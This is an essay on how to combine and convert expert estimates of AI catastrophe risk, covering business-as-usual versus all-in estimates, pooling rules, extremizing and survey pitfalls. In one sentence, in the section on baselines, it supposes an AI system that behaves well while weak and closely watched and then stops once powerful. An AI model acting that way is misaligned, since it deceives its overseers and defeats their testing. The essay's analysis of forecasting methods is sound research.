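Replacing the harmless futures in the earlier example with mild ones separates them. Dangerous and mild futures are again equally likely, and society responds in 90% of the dangerous ones and 30% of the mild ones. Without a response, the risk of catastrophe is 55% in dangerous futures and 5% in mild ones. With a response, it is 6% and 2%, respectively. Out of 2,000 imagined futures, the numbers in each case are as follows.

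| Case | Futures | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, no response | 100 | 55 |
| Dangerous, response | 900 | 54 |
| Mild, no response | 700 | 35 |
| Mild, response | 300 | 6 |
| Total | 2,000 | 150 |

Imposing no response leaves the danger as uncertain as before, so the risk is the average of 55% and 5%, which is 30%. Observing no response is evidence that the danger is more likely to be mild. Of the 800 futures without a response, 700 are mild. Catastrophe occurs in 90 of the 800, or 11.25%.

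The effect reverses when a response does come. Imposing a response gives 4%, the average of 6% and 2%. Observing one gives 5%, because three quarters of the futures with a response are dangerous.

The true all-in risk is 150 in 2,000, or 7.5%. The observed figures give the same result, since 0.4 × 11.25% + 0.6 × 5% = 7.5%. With the imposed figures, the formula gives 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 4% = 14.4%, nearly twice the true risk. The error comes from applying the overall 60% chance of a response to both kinds of future, when society responds far more often in the dangerous ones.

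The imposed figures, however, are the right ones for deciding whether to respond. In those figures, the response cuts the risk by 26 percentage points, from 30% to 4%. A legislator who compared the observed figures would see a fall from 11.25% to 5% and conclude that the response achieves very little. That comparison understates the effect because societies are more likely to respond when the risk is high.

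Observing no response lowers the estimated risk in this example only because society is more likely to respond when AI is dangerous. If the competition that makes AI dangerous also keeps governments from acting, observing no response raises the estimate. With the response rates swapped, so that society responds in 30% of dangerous futures and 90% of mild ones, the risk after observing no response is 48.75%, compared with 30% when the lack of response is imposed as an assumption.

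Survey questions rarely make clear which probability respondents should give. Kestin and Soares asked their audience to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention. One person might hold the level of danger fixed and imagine governments doing nothing. Another might reason that governments would leave the companies alone only if AI had given them no cause for alarm. Both would be following the instruction, but the second would give a lower probability of catastrophe.

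Climate modellers impose a condition of this kind. Van Vuuren and colleagues leave the damage from climate change out of all their scenarios, partly because other researchers will use the results to calculate that damage. They therefore judge the High scenario plausible only on the assumption that warming harms nobody, and they acknowledge that this assumption matters most where warming is greatest. In the companion High-to-Low scenario, emissions follow the High pathway until about mid-century and then fall steeply, which they suggest could happen if governments react to observed damage. An AI baseline in which nobody reacts to accidents has a similar weakness, because it becomes harder to believe the more dangerous AI is.

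### Whether AI has a baseline at all

A sceptic could still object that AI has no baseline to define. An asteroid's baseline is easy to define because it is the path the asteroid will follow if no one deflects it. For climate change, we can imagine people running factories and cars without regard to emissions. But AI exists only because people build it, and part of building it is getting it to do what its users want. Forecasters seem to imagine systems growing more capable while safety work makes no progress, and the sceptic would say that no company would develop a product that way. On this view, a probability that assumes such a baseline makes no sense either.

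The contrast with climate change is weaker than it looks because, as Hausfather and colleagues point out, clean technology did not get cheap by itself. Solar power is cheap partly because of American government research in the 1970s, later subsidies in Germany and Japan, and enormous Chinese investment. People now install panels to save money, so nobody can say exactly how much of today's solar power would exist without climate policy. Researchers still found it useful to compare a range of baselines, as long as they didn't treat any one as the truth.

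A precise definition can also make it unnecessary to imagine a world without safety work. The baseline might be that companies keep doing the reliability work their customers pay for, that laws stay as they were on 1 December 2026, and that no government or company delays a system on safety grounds beyond what those laws require. Ordinary product development is then part of a, and only what goes beyond the baseline counts as response. This approach works well for responses with a text and a date, such as a licensing law, a treaty or a moratorium.

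It works much less well for research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, came partly out of safety research and then helped turn language models into products people would pay for. If safety research had been frozen in 2016, chatbots would have developed differently, and no definition can separate the technique's contribution to safety from its usefulness. The objection is therefore strongest against the reading that freezes all effort, and weak against the one that freezes only the law.

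People who accept the definition will still disagree about how much commercial reliability work protects people. Customers notice when a system gives wrong answers, but they might not notice one that behaves well while it is weak and closely watched, then stops once it is powerful. Shah's expectation that developers would fix the underlying problems implies a fairly low a on this baseline, while someone who thinks ordinary testing would miss the worst failures should give a high one. They would at least be disagreeing about AI, since both would be picturing the same response.

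## What happens when mismatched estimates are averaged

Statisticians use the term "pooling" for combining several people's estimates into one number. Pooling makes sense when people have judged the same thing and reached different conclusions. But Ord's estimates of one in three and one in six rest on different assumptions, and their average, 25%, is not his estimate under either.

### The main pooling rules

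The arithmetic mean, or linear pool, is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of people. The median is the middle probability, or the mean of the middle two if the number of people is even.

Another way to pool estimates is to take the geometric mean of their odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 20% chance has odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The geometric mean of n people's odds is the nth root of their product, and dividing that by one plus itself turns it back into a probability. This method is also called the logarithmic pool, since it amounts to averaging the logarithms of the odds.

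The arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds differ most when one expert gives a very small probability. If one expert gives 10% and another gives 0.1%, the arithmetic mean is 5.05% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.04%. If the second expert then drops to 0.01%, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 0.33%.

Extremizing is an optional step that pushes a pooled probability away from 50% by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one. With a power of 1.5, a pooled 20% becomes 11% and a pooled 80% becomes 89%.

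All these rules require everyone to have judged the same event under the same conditions. Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, describe the problem as combining expert opinions about a single "quantity of interest". Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, build the requirement into their mathematics by having everyone assign probabilities to the same list of events. An all-in estimate and a business-as-usual estimate don't meet this requirement, even when they come from the same person.

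### Pooling the running example

Suppose everyone on a panel shares the beliefs of the analyst in the running example. They all think the risk is 30% if society does nothing more and 15% once the chance of a response is averaged in. A survey asks them for "the probability of an AI catastrophe". Half take this to mean business as usual and answer 30%, and the other half answer 15%.

The arithmetic mean is 22.5%. The geometric mean of the odds (0.429 and 0.176) is 0.275, which is a probability of 21.6%. The panel's members agree with each other, yet none of them believes either result under either reading.

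The median can be more sensitive than the mean to how one person reads the question. Suppose a panel of 11 people share the same beliefs, but six answer 15% and five answer 30%, so the median is 15%. If one of the six reads the question differently and answers 30% instead, the median rises to 30%. The same switch moves the arithmetic mean from 21.8% to 23.2%, and the geometric mean of odds from 20.9% to 22.3%. People often choose the median because a single extreme answer can't move it far, but that protection fails when the answers form two clusters of similar size.

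### How averaging shrinks the response

The arithmetic mean has a simple general form. Let w be the share of the panel that reports the business-as-usual estimate, a, while everyone else reports the all-in estimate, p. The mean is then

wa + (1 − w)p

Replacing p with (1 − r)a + rb and collecting terms gives

[1 − (1 − w)r]a + (1 − w)rb

This is the formula for an all-in estimate with the response probability r replaced by (1 − w)r. In the example, half the panel leaves out the response, so the mean implies a 30% chance of a response instead of 60%. If 80% of the panel leaves it out, the implied chance falls to 12% and the mean rises to 27%.

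Like the rest of the panel, the people who answered 30% think a response is more likely than not, but they left it out because of how they read the question. Averaging their answers with the others gives the same result as if they were certain that no response would come. Counting half the panel at a 0% chance of a response and half at 60% gives an average chance of 30%.

The other rules have no equally simple formula, but we can still calculate the response probability that would make each pooled number correct as an all-in estimate.

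| Pooling rule, half the panel at 30% and half at 15% | Pooled number | Response probability it would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 22.5% | 30% |
| Median | 22.5% | 30% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 21.6% | 34% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized with a power of 1.5 | 12.6% | 70% |
| What every member believes | 15% | 60% |

Members of real panels have different beliefs, but the arithmetic result still holds on average. If how people read the question is unrelated to what they believe, the mean includes a fraction 1 − w of the average reduction that the panel expects from a response. This also holds when society responds more often if AI is dangerous. In the earlier example of an alert society, the risk is 30% with no response imposed and 7.5% all-in. A panel split evenly between those answers has a mean of 18.75%, which includes half of the expected reduction. In practice the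 fraction could be larger, because people who expect a large reduction from a response may also be more likely to include a response in their estimates.

Some people might make the opposite assumption and report the with-response estimate, b. Errors in both directions can cancel. If five members of a ten-person panel answer 15%, two answer 30% and three answer 5%, the mean is 15%. The errors cancel only because 60% of the five members who assumed something about the response assumed that it happens, and the probability that it happens is also 60%. Someone reading the survey could not tell whether the mean was right by luck or because it was reliable.

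### False disagreement

In print, the panel would seem to disagree, as the analyst and her colleague did after they spoke to the two journalists. A reader might wrongly attribute the gap between the estimates to different views on how soon superintelligence will arrive or how hard it would be to control.

Mismatched questions can also hide real disagreement. The analyst's estimate is 30% assuming business as usual and 15% all-in, after accounting for how society might respond. Someone who thinks the technology is half as dangerous, and who assumes business as usual, will also say 15%. Someone whose business-as-usual estimate is 20% will even look more worried than the analyst if the analyst gives the all-in figure.

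Different assumptions about society's response can explain only a limited amount of disagreement. The ratio between the two answers is 1/(1 − re), which is 2 in the running example. It would reach 1,000 only if a person expected the response to remove 99.9% of the risk. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the highest superforecaster estimate of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Different assumptions about the response may account for a factor of two or ten in that range, but the rest must come from real differences of opinion or from the difficulty of putting numbers on very small probabilities.

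### False trends

If a survey is run twice, the average can change because a different share of respondents left out society's response. Suppose everyone would estimate a 30% risk under business as usual and a 15% risk if society responds. If 20% of respondents report the business-as-usual estimate in the first round and 60% do in the second, the mean rises from 18% to 24% and the median from 15% to 30%, though nobody has become more worried.

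Repeating the question word for word does not prevent this if the question never mentions the societal response, as is the case with the question Grace and colleagues asked. People could read it differently between rounds because of events such as the first AI laws, which might remind more respondents that governments can act. The survey could also reach a different group of people.

A change in the mix can raise the mean even when the estimate under each assumption falls. Suppose that between the two rounds everyone comes to think the technology is somewhat safer, so the business-as-usual estimate falls from 30% to 25% and the all-in estimate from 15% to 12.5%. With the same change in the mix as before, the mean still rises from 18% to 20%.

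Even with a constant mix, the pooled number changes too little after news about the response. If a promising treaty negotiation raises the chance of a response from 60% to 80%, the all-in estimate falls by five percentage points, from 15% to 10%. The mean of the evenly split panel falls by only half as much, from 22.5% to 20%, because the treaty's prospects don't affect the question that half of its members are answering.

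### Extremizing a difference of question

The argument for extremizing is that people often know different things. Dietrich and List imagine a panel of climate experts who each put the probability of some event at 90%, based on separate private evidence. Together they have more evidence than any one of them, so the pooled probability should be above 90%. If their separate evidence had led each of them to 10%, the pooled probability should be below 10%. But if they all have the same evidence, pooling adds none, so the probability should stay the same.

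The panel in the running example has no private evidence. Extremizing its geometric mean with a power of 1.5 gives 12.6%, below the 15% that every member believes. A power of 2.5 gives 3.8%, which is lower than the 5% they would all give if the response were certain.

Extremizing also widens the gap between groups that answered different questions. Suppose two panels again hold identical beliefs, but one gives only business-as-usual estimates and the other only all-in estimates. Extremizing with a power of 1.5 moves their pooled estimates from 30% and 15% to 21.9% and 6.9%, so a twofold gap becomes more than threefold. If the pooled estimates are on either side of 50%, they move in opposite directions. For example, 60% rises to 65% while 30% falls to 22%. In the surveys discussed earlier, the Harvard audience's median would stay at 50%, while the AI researchers' median would fall from 5%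 to 1.2%.

Some forecasters suspect that extremizing works better when estimates vary more, because the variation suggests that people know different things. On a panel with mismatched questions, acting on that idea would mean extremizing more when the variation comes from the wording.

Extremizing estimates of AI catastrophe has a further problem, which would remain even if everyone answered the same question. Extremizing pushes a number away from 50%, which is right only if people would have started near 50% without their private evidence, and people who estimate AI risk have never agreed on a starting point. Suppose two people both start at 1%, and each finds separate evidence that raises their estimate to 15%. Combining their evidence gives a probability of about 75%, whereas extremizing would give one below 15%.

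### The case for each rule

Dietrich and List defend the arithmetic mean mainly on grounds of fairness. One might want a group's probability for an event to depend only on what its members think about that event, and want the group to adopt any opinion they all share. Mathematicians proved in the early 1980s that, when there are more than two possible outcomes, only arithmetic means, weighted or unweighted, satisfy both conditions. A practical advantage is that nobody can change the group's probability of snow by adding a question about hail. But Dietrich and List do not think the arithmetic mean is justified as a way of using the group's evidence.

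When people have the same information, one reason to prefer the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether the group learns something before pooling or after. Suppose two people answer the same question with estimates of 30% and 15%, and then a warning sign appears that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. With the geometric mean of odds, the result is 73.3% whether they update first or pool first. With the arithmetic mean, updating first gives 72.5% and pooling first gives 74.4%, so someone who controlled the timing of the news could influence the result.

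Defenders of the arithmetic mean reply that new evidence also shows who predicted it better, so the group should then give that person more weight. If it adjusts the weights in proportion to the probability each person had given to the evidence, the arithmetic mean no longer depends on the order either. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who has two experts' estimates, 10% and 1%, and no idea which expert to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If exactly one expert is right and each is equally likely to be right, 5.5% is the correct probability.

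Some evidence also comes from forecasts that could later be checked. *Aggregating forecasts* cites Satopää and colleagues, who pooled predictions from about 1,300 forecasters on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median, and an extremized version did best. On roughly 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the average squared error was 0.130 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the arithmetic mean. Extremizing with a power of 2.5 made the Metaculus results slightly worse, but a power of 1.5 improved them on recent questions.

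These differences are small, and the best power depends on how underconfident a particular group has been in the past, for which there is no record on AI catastrophe. The comparisons also used questions with written rules for deciding the answer, so the forecasters were all predicting much the same thing, and the results show which way of combining estimates works best once people agree on the question.

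### A dispute over means in 2022

The choice of mean became a serious issue in 2022, when the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation, offered prizes for essays that changed its mind about AI. Its central estimate of the chance of catastrophe if advanced AI is built was 15%, and it gave 3% as an example of an estimate that would make it change its approach. One entrant, a health economist, put the risk from an out-of-control AI at 1.6%.

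The figure came from a survey of 42 readers of blogs and forums where people discuss AI risk. They gave probabilities for six steps adapted from Carlsmith's chain of premises, each conditional on the steps before it. The entrant then created 5,000 artificial respondents by picking a real person's answer at random for each step. The entrant multiplied each artificial respondent's six answers together and took the geometric mean of the resulting odds. The arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 results was 9.65%, well above the fund's threshold.

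| How the six answers were combined | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own answers multiplied together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed at random between people | 9.65% | 1.6% |

The choice of mean changed the result by a factor of six or more, while mixing people's answers changed it by a factor of less than two. Mixing changes the result because some people are gloomy about every step and others are hopeful about every step. Suppose one person gives 10% for each of the six steps and another gives 99%. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, with an arithmetic mean of 47%. Mixing their answers at random lowers the mean to 2.6%, because almost every artificial respondent then has at least one 10% answer.

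Commenters argued that the geometric mean was wrong for the way the essay presented its results. The entrant had described the 5,000 results as worlds we might be living in, with a 7.6% chance of a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or 2.7%, so the overall risk can't be 1.6%.

One critic illustrated the point with a bet. You win if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair. The other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and you don't know which. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, and if both are equally likely, it is 25% overall. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the bet gains $5 on average, so it is worth taking. Combining the two chances with the geometric mean of odds gives 9% instead, which makes the bet look bad.

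The critic accepted the geometric mean for combining different experts' opinions, but thought anyone who then had to act should use the arithmetic mean over their own remaining uncertainty. The entrant replied that there might be no principled reason to prefer either mean for this data, and that the spread of results mattered more than any single number. About half of the artificial respondents had estimates below 3%.

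The critics were right that if the results are possible states of the world with probabilities attached, the ordinary rules of probability require an arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is defensible if the results are only opinions. The essay's 1.6% figure depends on treating them as opinions, but its conclusion that we probably live in a safe world depends on treating them as possible states of the world.

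Neither mean could have shown what the respondents were assuming. The entrant acknowledged that some had assumed no other existential catastrophe would come first, while others had not. One of the six steps was whether a misbehaving AI would disempower humanity or people would stop it. Respondents who called themselves experts put the chance that people would fail at about three in four, and the others put it at roughly even. This step accounted for almost all the difference between the two groups' overall estimates. It is also the step where society's response matters most, yet the question did not specify what laws, safeguards or emergency plans to assume.

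### Why no choice of mean repairs the mismatch

Two panels could return the same list of answers, half of them 30% and half 15%, for different reasons. On the first panel, the members all share the analyst's beliefs but have read the question in two ways, so the correct all-in estimate is 15%. On the second, everyone has given an all-in estimate and they really disagree, so an estimate between the two is reasonable. A pooling rule uses only the list, so it gives both panels the same result, which will be wrong for at least one of them.

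A card game gives a more extreme case. Three players each draw one card from a shuffled jack, queen and king, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards and privately write down the chance that the third player will win. Both write 50%. A player holding the king would have written 0%, so the third player must have the king and is certain to win. If two people each gave a 50% chance of heads on a fair coin toss, the correct combined estimate would be 50%.

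Some rules happen to give the right number. On the evenly split panel, extremizing the geometric mean of odds with a power of 1.34 gives 15%. But if 80% of the panel had left out the response, the power would have to be 1.69. Finding the right power requires knowing how many people left out the response and what their all-in estimates would have been, and extremizing would be unnecessary with that information.

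A better argument for the arithmetic mean is based on the formula for p, but it has two problems when applied to a survey. The formula is a weighted arithmetic mean of estimates that make different assumptions, and forecasters often recommend such a mean for models whose assumptions exclude each other. However, the formula weights each estimate by the probability that its assumption will turn out to be true, while a survey average weights it by the share of people who happened to read the question that way. That share has nothing to do with how likely governments are to act. The two answers in the example also don't exclude each other, because the all-in estimate already includes the business-as-usual one.

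The geometric mean handles new evidence well only when everyone receives the same evidence, so that property doesn't help here. The half of the panel that answers 30% has assumed that no response will come, and the other half has not. Assuming something is also different from learning it, but methods that combine private evidence would treat the assumption as one person's discovery that should inform the whole group's estimate.

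The geometric result even depends on how the outcomes are listed. The pooled risk is 21.6% if the only outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe. It rises to 30% if outcomes with and without a response are listed separately, because anyone who assumes no response gives zero probability to every outcome that includes one, and multiplying by zero eliminates those outcomes for the whole group. Dietrich and List avoid such cases by allowing geometric pooling only when everybody gives every possible outcome a nonzero probability. A business-as-usual estimate doesn't meet this condition because it rules out a response by assumption.

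Reporting a range instead of an average does not solve the problem. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) surveys methods that use imprecise probabilities, which allow a range of values instead of a single one. A range of 15% to 30% would suggest that the panel is unsure how large the risk is, even though its members agree on both figures and on what each one means.

A more promising approach comes from *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized Part two* (Dietrich and List, 2014), which distinguishes basic events from events that derive from them and proposes combining people's opinions about the basic ones first. For AI, that would mean pooling estimates of how likely a societal response is and how high the risk would be with and without it, then calculating the overall risk from the pooled estimates. This requires several numbers from each person, and most published estimates consist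 of only one.

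## Converting estimates to a common baseline

A common baseline is one stated assumption about the response, to which an analyst converts every estimate before pooling. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the target, meaning the kind of estimate that suits the decision at hand.
2. Label each estimate as business-as-usual, with-response, all-in or unknown.
3. Convert the estimates that don't match the target.
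4. Pool the results.
5. Report how far the answer moves when the doubtful inputs change.

Converting the estimates takes only easy arithmetic, but it is hard to find out what each expert assumed, because no formula can recover assumptions they didn't state.

### Choosing the target

Someone who must bear the risk whatever society does needs an estimate that averages over the possible societal responses, weighted by their likelihood. A pension fund, for example, can't control whether governments adopt the package of laws and safety work in the running example, so it needs the averaged probability of catastrophe, which is 15%.

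A legislator who is deciding whether to pass the package needs the pair (a, b), here 30% and 5%. The difference of 25 percentage points is what the package would achieve, and she can weigh it against the cost. The all-in 15% hides that difference, and it also contains a guess about how she will vote. (Both numbers in the pair should describe imposed conditions, not observed ones, for the reasons given earlier.)

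A reader's comment under *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) illustrates the danger with an asteroid. If people were certain to deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the all-in risk would be about zero, but only because of their response. It would be a mistake to conclude from the low risk that nobody needs to deflect asteroids.

Many decision-makers control only part of the response. A government can pass its own laws but not another country's, so it needs two estimates, one without its own action and one with it, each averaged over what everyone else might do. Shah's 10% leaves out additional work by longtermists but counts on other people's caution, so it is close to the first estimate a longtermist donor needs. It would be the wrong number for a government because it already includes some of what governments might do.

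### The two conversions

The response discount turns a business-as-usual estimate into an all-in estimate, and dividing by it reverses the conversion:

p = a(1 − re)

a = p/(1 − re)

Each conversion requires the response probability r and the effectiveness e, or at least their product. Both must refer to the same response and be measured from the same baseline, and the estimates must share an endpoint and a time horizon. A with-response estimate b must also be converted using a = b/(1 − e).

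The formulas also assume that society is no more likely to respond when AI is dangerous than when it is safe. In the earlier example of an alert society, the all-in risk was 7.5%. Dividing by the discount of 0.5 gives 15%, but the risk with no response imposed was 30%.

Dividing by the discount becomes unreliable when people expect a strong response. Suppose an expert's all-in estimate is 5%. If re is 0.8, the business-as-usual estimate is 25%. If re is 0.9, it is 50%, and if re is 0.95, it is 100%. Few people could say whether their own expectations amount to 0.8 or 0.9. A result above 100% at least shows that the expert's all-in estimate is inconsistent with the assumed discount.

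Ord's totals for all existential risks, one in six and one in three, imply a discount of 0.5 for society's response. Removing the same discount from his 10% for AI gives 20%, but only if the response to AI is as likely and as effective as the response to existential risks in general.

His other figures limit that assumption. If we add the risks together, everything except AI accounts for about 7 of the 17 percentage points in his all-in total. If the expected response didn't reduce those other risks, AI's business-as-usual figure would have to be about 27% to bring the total up to one in three. If the response didn't reduce AI risk, the figure would stay at 10%. Ord named AI and engineered pandemics as the risks he expects people to respond to, so 10% is implausible. If the response halves the pandemic risk and leaves the remaining risks unchanged, AI's figure would be about 23%, so 20% is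 a reasonable guess.

### What can be recovered with less information

Often r or e is missing, but the conversion may still give a range. Suppose an expert gives an all-in estimate of 15% and a 60% chance of a response, without saying how well the response would work. If the response never raises the risk, the business-as-usual estimate a is lowest when the response is useless, because then a and b both equal p. It is highest when the response is perfect, because then b is zero and all of the risk comes from futures without a response, so p = (1 − r)a and a = p/(1 − r). The business-as-usual estimate is therefore between 15% and 37.5%, a range that includes the running example's 30%.

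With a 90% chance of a response, the upper limit would be 150%, so we have to cap it at 100%. We then learn little except that a is at least 15%.

The table gives the equivalent ranges for other gaps, using the running example's numbers.

| Known | Wanted | Range | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and r | a | p to p/(1 − r) | 15% to 37.5% |
| p and e | a | p to p/(1 − e) | 15% to 90% |
| a and r | p | a(1 − r) to a | 12% to 30% |
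| a and e | p | a(1 − e) to a | 5% to 30% |
| a only | p | 0 to a | 0% to 30% |

In this example, knowing r narrows the range more than knowing e, because e is so high. Rough estimates of both can narrow it more than an exact value for only one. If r is between 40% and 70% and e is between 50% and 90%, the all-in 15% implies a business-as-usual estimate between about 19% and 41%.

All of these ranges hold only if the response never makes things worse. If a badly designed law could raise the risk, the lower limit on a no longer applies. An expert might believe that AI is harmless if left alone, so that a is zero, but that a clumsy response is 60% likely and would cause a catastrophe 25% of the time. The all-in estimate would still be 15%.

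### Estimates without a label

Suppose someone has published an estimate of 30% without stating the assumptions behind it. If it is an all-in estimate, it can stay as it is. If it is a business-as-usual estimate, the example's discount lowers it to 15%. The safest course is to report the range, 15% to 30%.

An analyst who needs one number can average the values under the two readings, weighting each by the probability that the expert meant it. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) finds that a weighted average gives the correct probability when several interpretations are possible and only one applies. If the wording suggests a two-thirds chance that the expert meant business as usual, the all-in value is 2/3 × 15% + 1/3 × 30%, or 20%.

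This calculation, unlike an average of a mixed panel's raw answers, combines two all-in values, weighted by the analyst's probabilities for what the expert meant.

Collecting more unlabelled answers doesn't reduce this uncertainty. If 1,000 people answer 30% to the same vague question, the pooled all-in value could still be anywhere from 15% to 30%, because the analyst doesn't know how many left out society's response. Asking a few dozen of them whether they included it would help far more than collecting another 1,000 answers.

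### Whose response probability to use

Experts disagree about how likely a response is, so an analyst must choose between each expert's own r and one shared value for everybody.

Using a shared r instead of the expert's own replaces part of what the expert believes. This can be sensible, because someone who understands neural networks may know little about how legislatures work. The analyst could take a and b from AI researchers and r from people who forecast politics. The result is then the analyst's model, and presenting it as the researchers' opinion would be misleading.

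Consider two experts with very different views.

| | Response probability, r | Business-as-usual estimate, a | With-response estimate, b | All-in estimate, p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 90% | 50% | 5% | 9.5% |
| Expert 2 | 10% | 10% | 5% | 9.5% |

Expert 1 thinks the technology is very dangerous but that society will almost certainly deal with it. Expert 2 thinks it is much less dangerous and expects society to do little. If the analyst uses an r of 50% for both, their all-in estimates become 27.5% and 7.5%.

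An analyst can use a shared r to add a response to a business-as-usual estimate, but removing the response from an all-in estimate requires the r that the expert used. Suppose the analyst knows only that expert 1 gives an all-in estimate of 9.5% and thinks the response would remove 90% of the risk. Dividing 9.5% by a discount based on the shared r of 50% gives a business-as-usual estimate of about 17%, but expert 1's is really 50%. To convert an all-in estimate from the expert's r to the shared one, the analyst should divide by the expert's own discount and multiply by the shared discount. For expert 1, this gives 9.5% ÷ 0.19 × 0.55 = 27.5%.

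Replacing r may also be a mistake even when every number is known. Expert 1 may expect a response *because* the danger will be obvious. The shared r combines a 50% risk with an even chance that nobody acts, which expert 1 might find absurd.

### Why the order of operations matters

Both experts' all-in estimates are 9.5%, so the average is also 9.5%. But if an analyst averages the parts first, the mean response probability is 50%, the mean business-as-usual estimate is 30% and the mean with-response estimate is 5%. The formula then gives 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%, nearly twice the estimate both experts gave.

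The gap arises because expert 1 expects both a high chance of a response and a large benefit from it, and averaging each part separately loses that pairing. Swapping the experts' response probabilities shows this.

| Response probability | With expert 1's risks (50% and 5%) | With expert 2's risks (10% and 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1's, 90% | 9.5% | 5.5% |
| Expert 2's, 10% | 45.5% | 9.5% |

The average of the four combinations is 17.5%. Averaging the parts first therefore gives equal weight to every combination, including the 45.5% that neither expert believes. The essay that drew attention in the Future Fund's contest combined people's answers in a similar way.

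The error can also go in the other direction. If the expert with the 50% estimate were the one who expected no response, the two all-in estimates would be 45.5% and 5.5%, with a mean of 25.5%. Averaging the parts would still give 17.5%, which is too low. If the experts share the same r, the arithmetic mean is the same whether the parts are averaged before or after they are combined. *Combining Evidence* (2022) describes a related result for experts who all treat two events as independent. Averaging their probabilities usually makes the events dependent, but not if all the experts give one of the events the same probability.

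One can also average the experts' probabilities for each complete outcome, such as "no response, then catastrophe". Expert 1 gives that outcome 5% and expert 2 gives it 9%, so the mean is 7%. The mean chance of no response is 50%. Dividing 7% by 50% gives a pooled risk of 14% without a response, whereas the experts' own estimates of that risk, 50% and 10%, average 30%. The all-in result is still 9.5%.

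The 14% is low because expert 2, who expects no response, supplies nine tenths of the pooled probability that none occurs. That weighting makes sense after no response has come, since expert 2 predicted it better. But a legislator who wants to know what would happen if she voted against the package should use 30%, because her vote is not evidence about which expert understands AI.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis using Bayesian Inference* (2022) cites O'Hagan and colleagues for the proven result that no pooling rule gives the same answer before and after pooling both when people update their probabilities and when they add up the probabilities of separate outcomes. Lindley, and Genest and Zidek, replied that there is no reason to expect a group's pooled probabilities to behave like one person's. *On the Aggregation of Individual Probability Estimates*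 objects to a different impossibility theorem, by Norman Dalkey, because the theorem assumes that the group's estimate depends only on its members' numbers and not on what the event is. That assumption is clearly wrong for catastrophe estimates, since an estimate of 30% should be treated differently depending on which societal response the forecaster assumed.

For an all-in target, the best default is to convert each expert's estimate with that expert's own r and e, and then pool the results. This keeps each expert's beliefs intact. The analyst should also publish the parts of each estimate, because the agreement on 9.5% is fragile. If the response fails to come, the two experts' estimates will move to 50% and 10%. Philippe Mongin calls agreement on a choice for different reasons "spurious unanimity" and argues that it should carry less authority.

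The parts of an estimate can also help readers judge the expert who gave it. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) gives an example in which someone asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and also whether he is an extraterrestrial. A professor who takes the extraterrestrial possibility seriously loses all credibility on the address. Averaging only the answers about the address would ignore that information. Similarly, a reader might trust an all-in estimate of 9.5% until learning that it depends on a 90% chance of a treaty.

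### Fitting one set of probabilities to mixed answers

Statisticians have methods for combining answers to different but related questions without converting them one at a time. The answers will usually be incoherent, meaning no single set of probabilities could produce all of them. *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance* (Osherson and Vardi, 2006) aims to revise a panel's answers into a coherent set that best represents what the panel knows.

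*Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, by Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, describes how the method finds the coherent probabilities closest to the panel's answers, measured by the sum of squared differences. If every member is coherent and answers the same questions, the result is the arithmetic mean. The method also works when each person answers only some of the questions, or when someone puts the chance of two things both happening above the chance of one of them. Such incoherence is common. When Osherson, Lane and colleagues asked college students about the weather in *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, none gave a coherent set of answers.

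Finding the closest coherent set is too slow for large panels, so Predd and colleagues adjusted small groups of related answers to make them coherent, one group at a time. They tested this on forecasts by business students, basketball fans and Houston homeowners, each of whom judged 10 simple events and 24 combinations of events. In all five data sets, the average squared error was lower than with the arithmetic mean. It was 0.245 rather than 0.286 for the stock-market forecasts, and 0.220 rather than 0.234 for the homeowners. Processing the largest data set, with 1,598 different events, took about ten seconds, whereas an earlier program had needed hours.

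Those combinations used "and", "or" and "not". Mixing business-as-usual and all-in estimates also requires conditional probabilities, such as the chance of catastrophe if no response occurs. *Coherent Approximation of Distributed Expert Assessments* (Jones, 2011) extends the approach to conditional probabilities. Many complete sets of probabilities can fit each conditional answer, and Jones searches for the set that comes closest overall to fitting everyone's answers.

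The extension has a weakness when several experts disagree about the risk without a response. The fit can match all their estimates by giving "no response" a probability of zero, because no estimate of the risk in that case would then count as wrong. Jones prevents this by ruling out solutions that give the condition less than a minimum probability. An analyst working on AI risk would have to choose that minimum, and the choice could affect the estimated chance of a response.

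People who supply more numbers can also gain more influence. *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) gives an example with three outcomes, exactly one of which must occur. Amira gives them 30%, 60% and 10%. Benito gives the first two 20% and 60%, which leaves 20% for the third. If he states the third number, the method's combined estimate for the first outcome is 25%. If he leaves it out, the estimate is 26.25%, closer to Amira's, although his beliefs are the same. The paper proposes filling in whatever each person's answers imply before combining them. On an AI panel, that would stop an expert from gaining weight by reporting a, b and r and also the p they imply.

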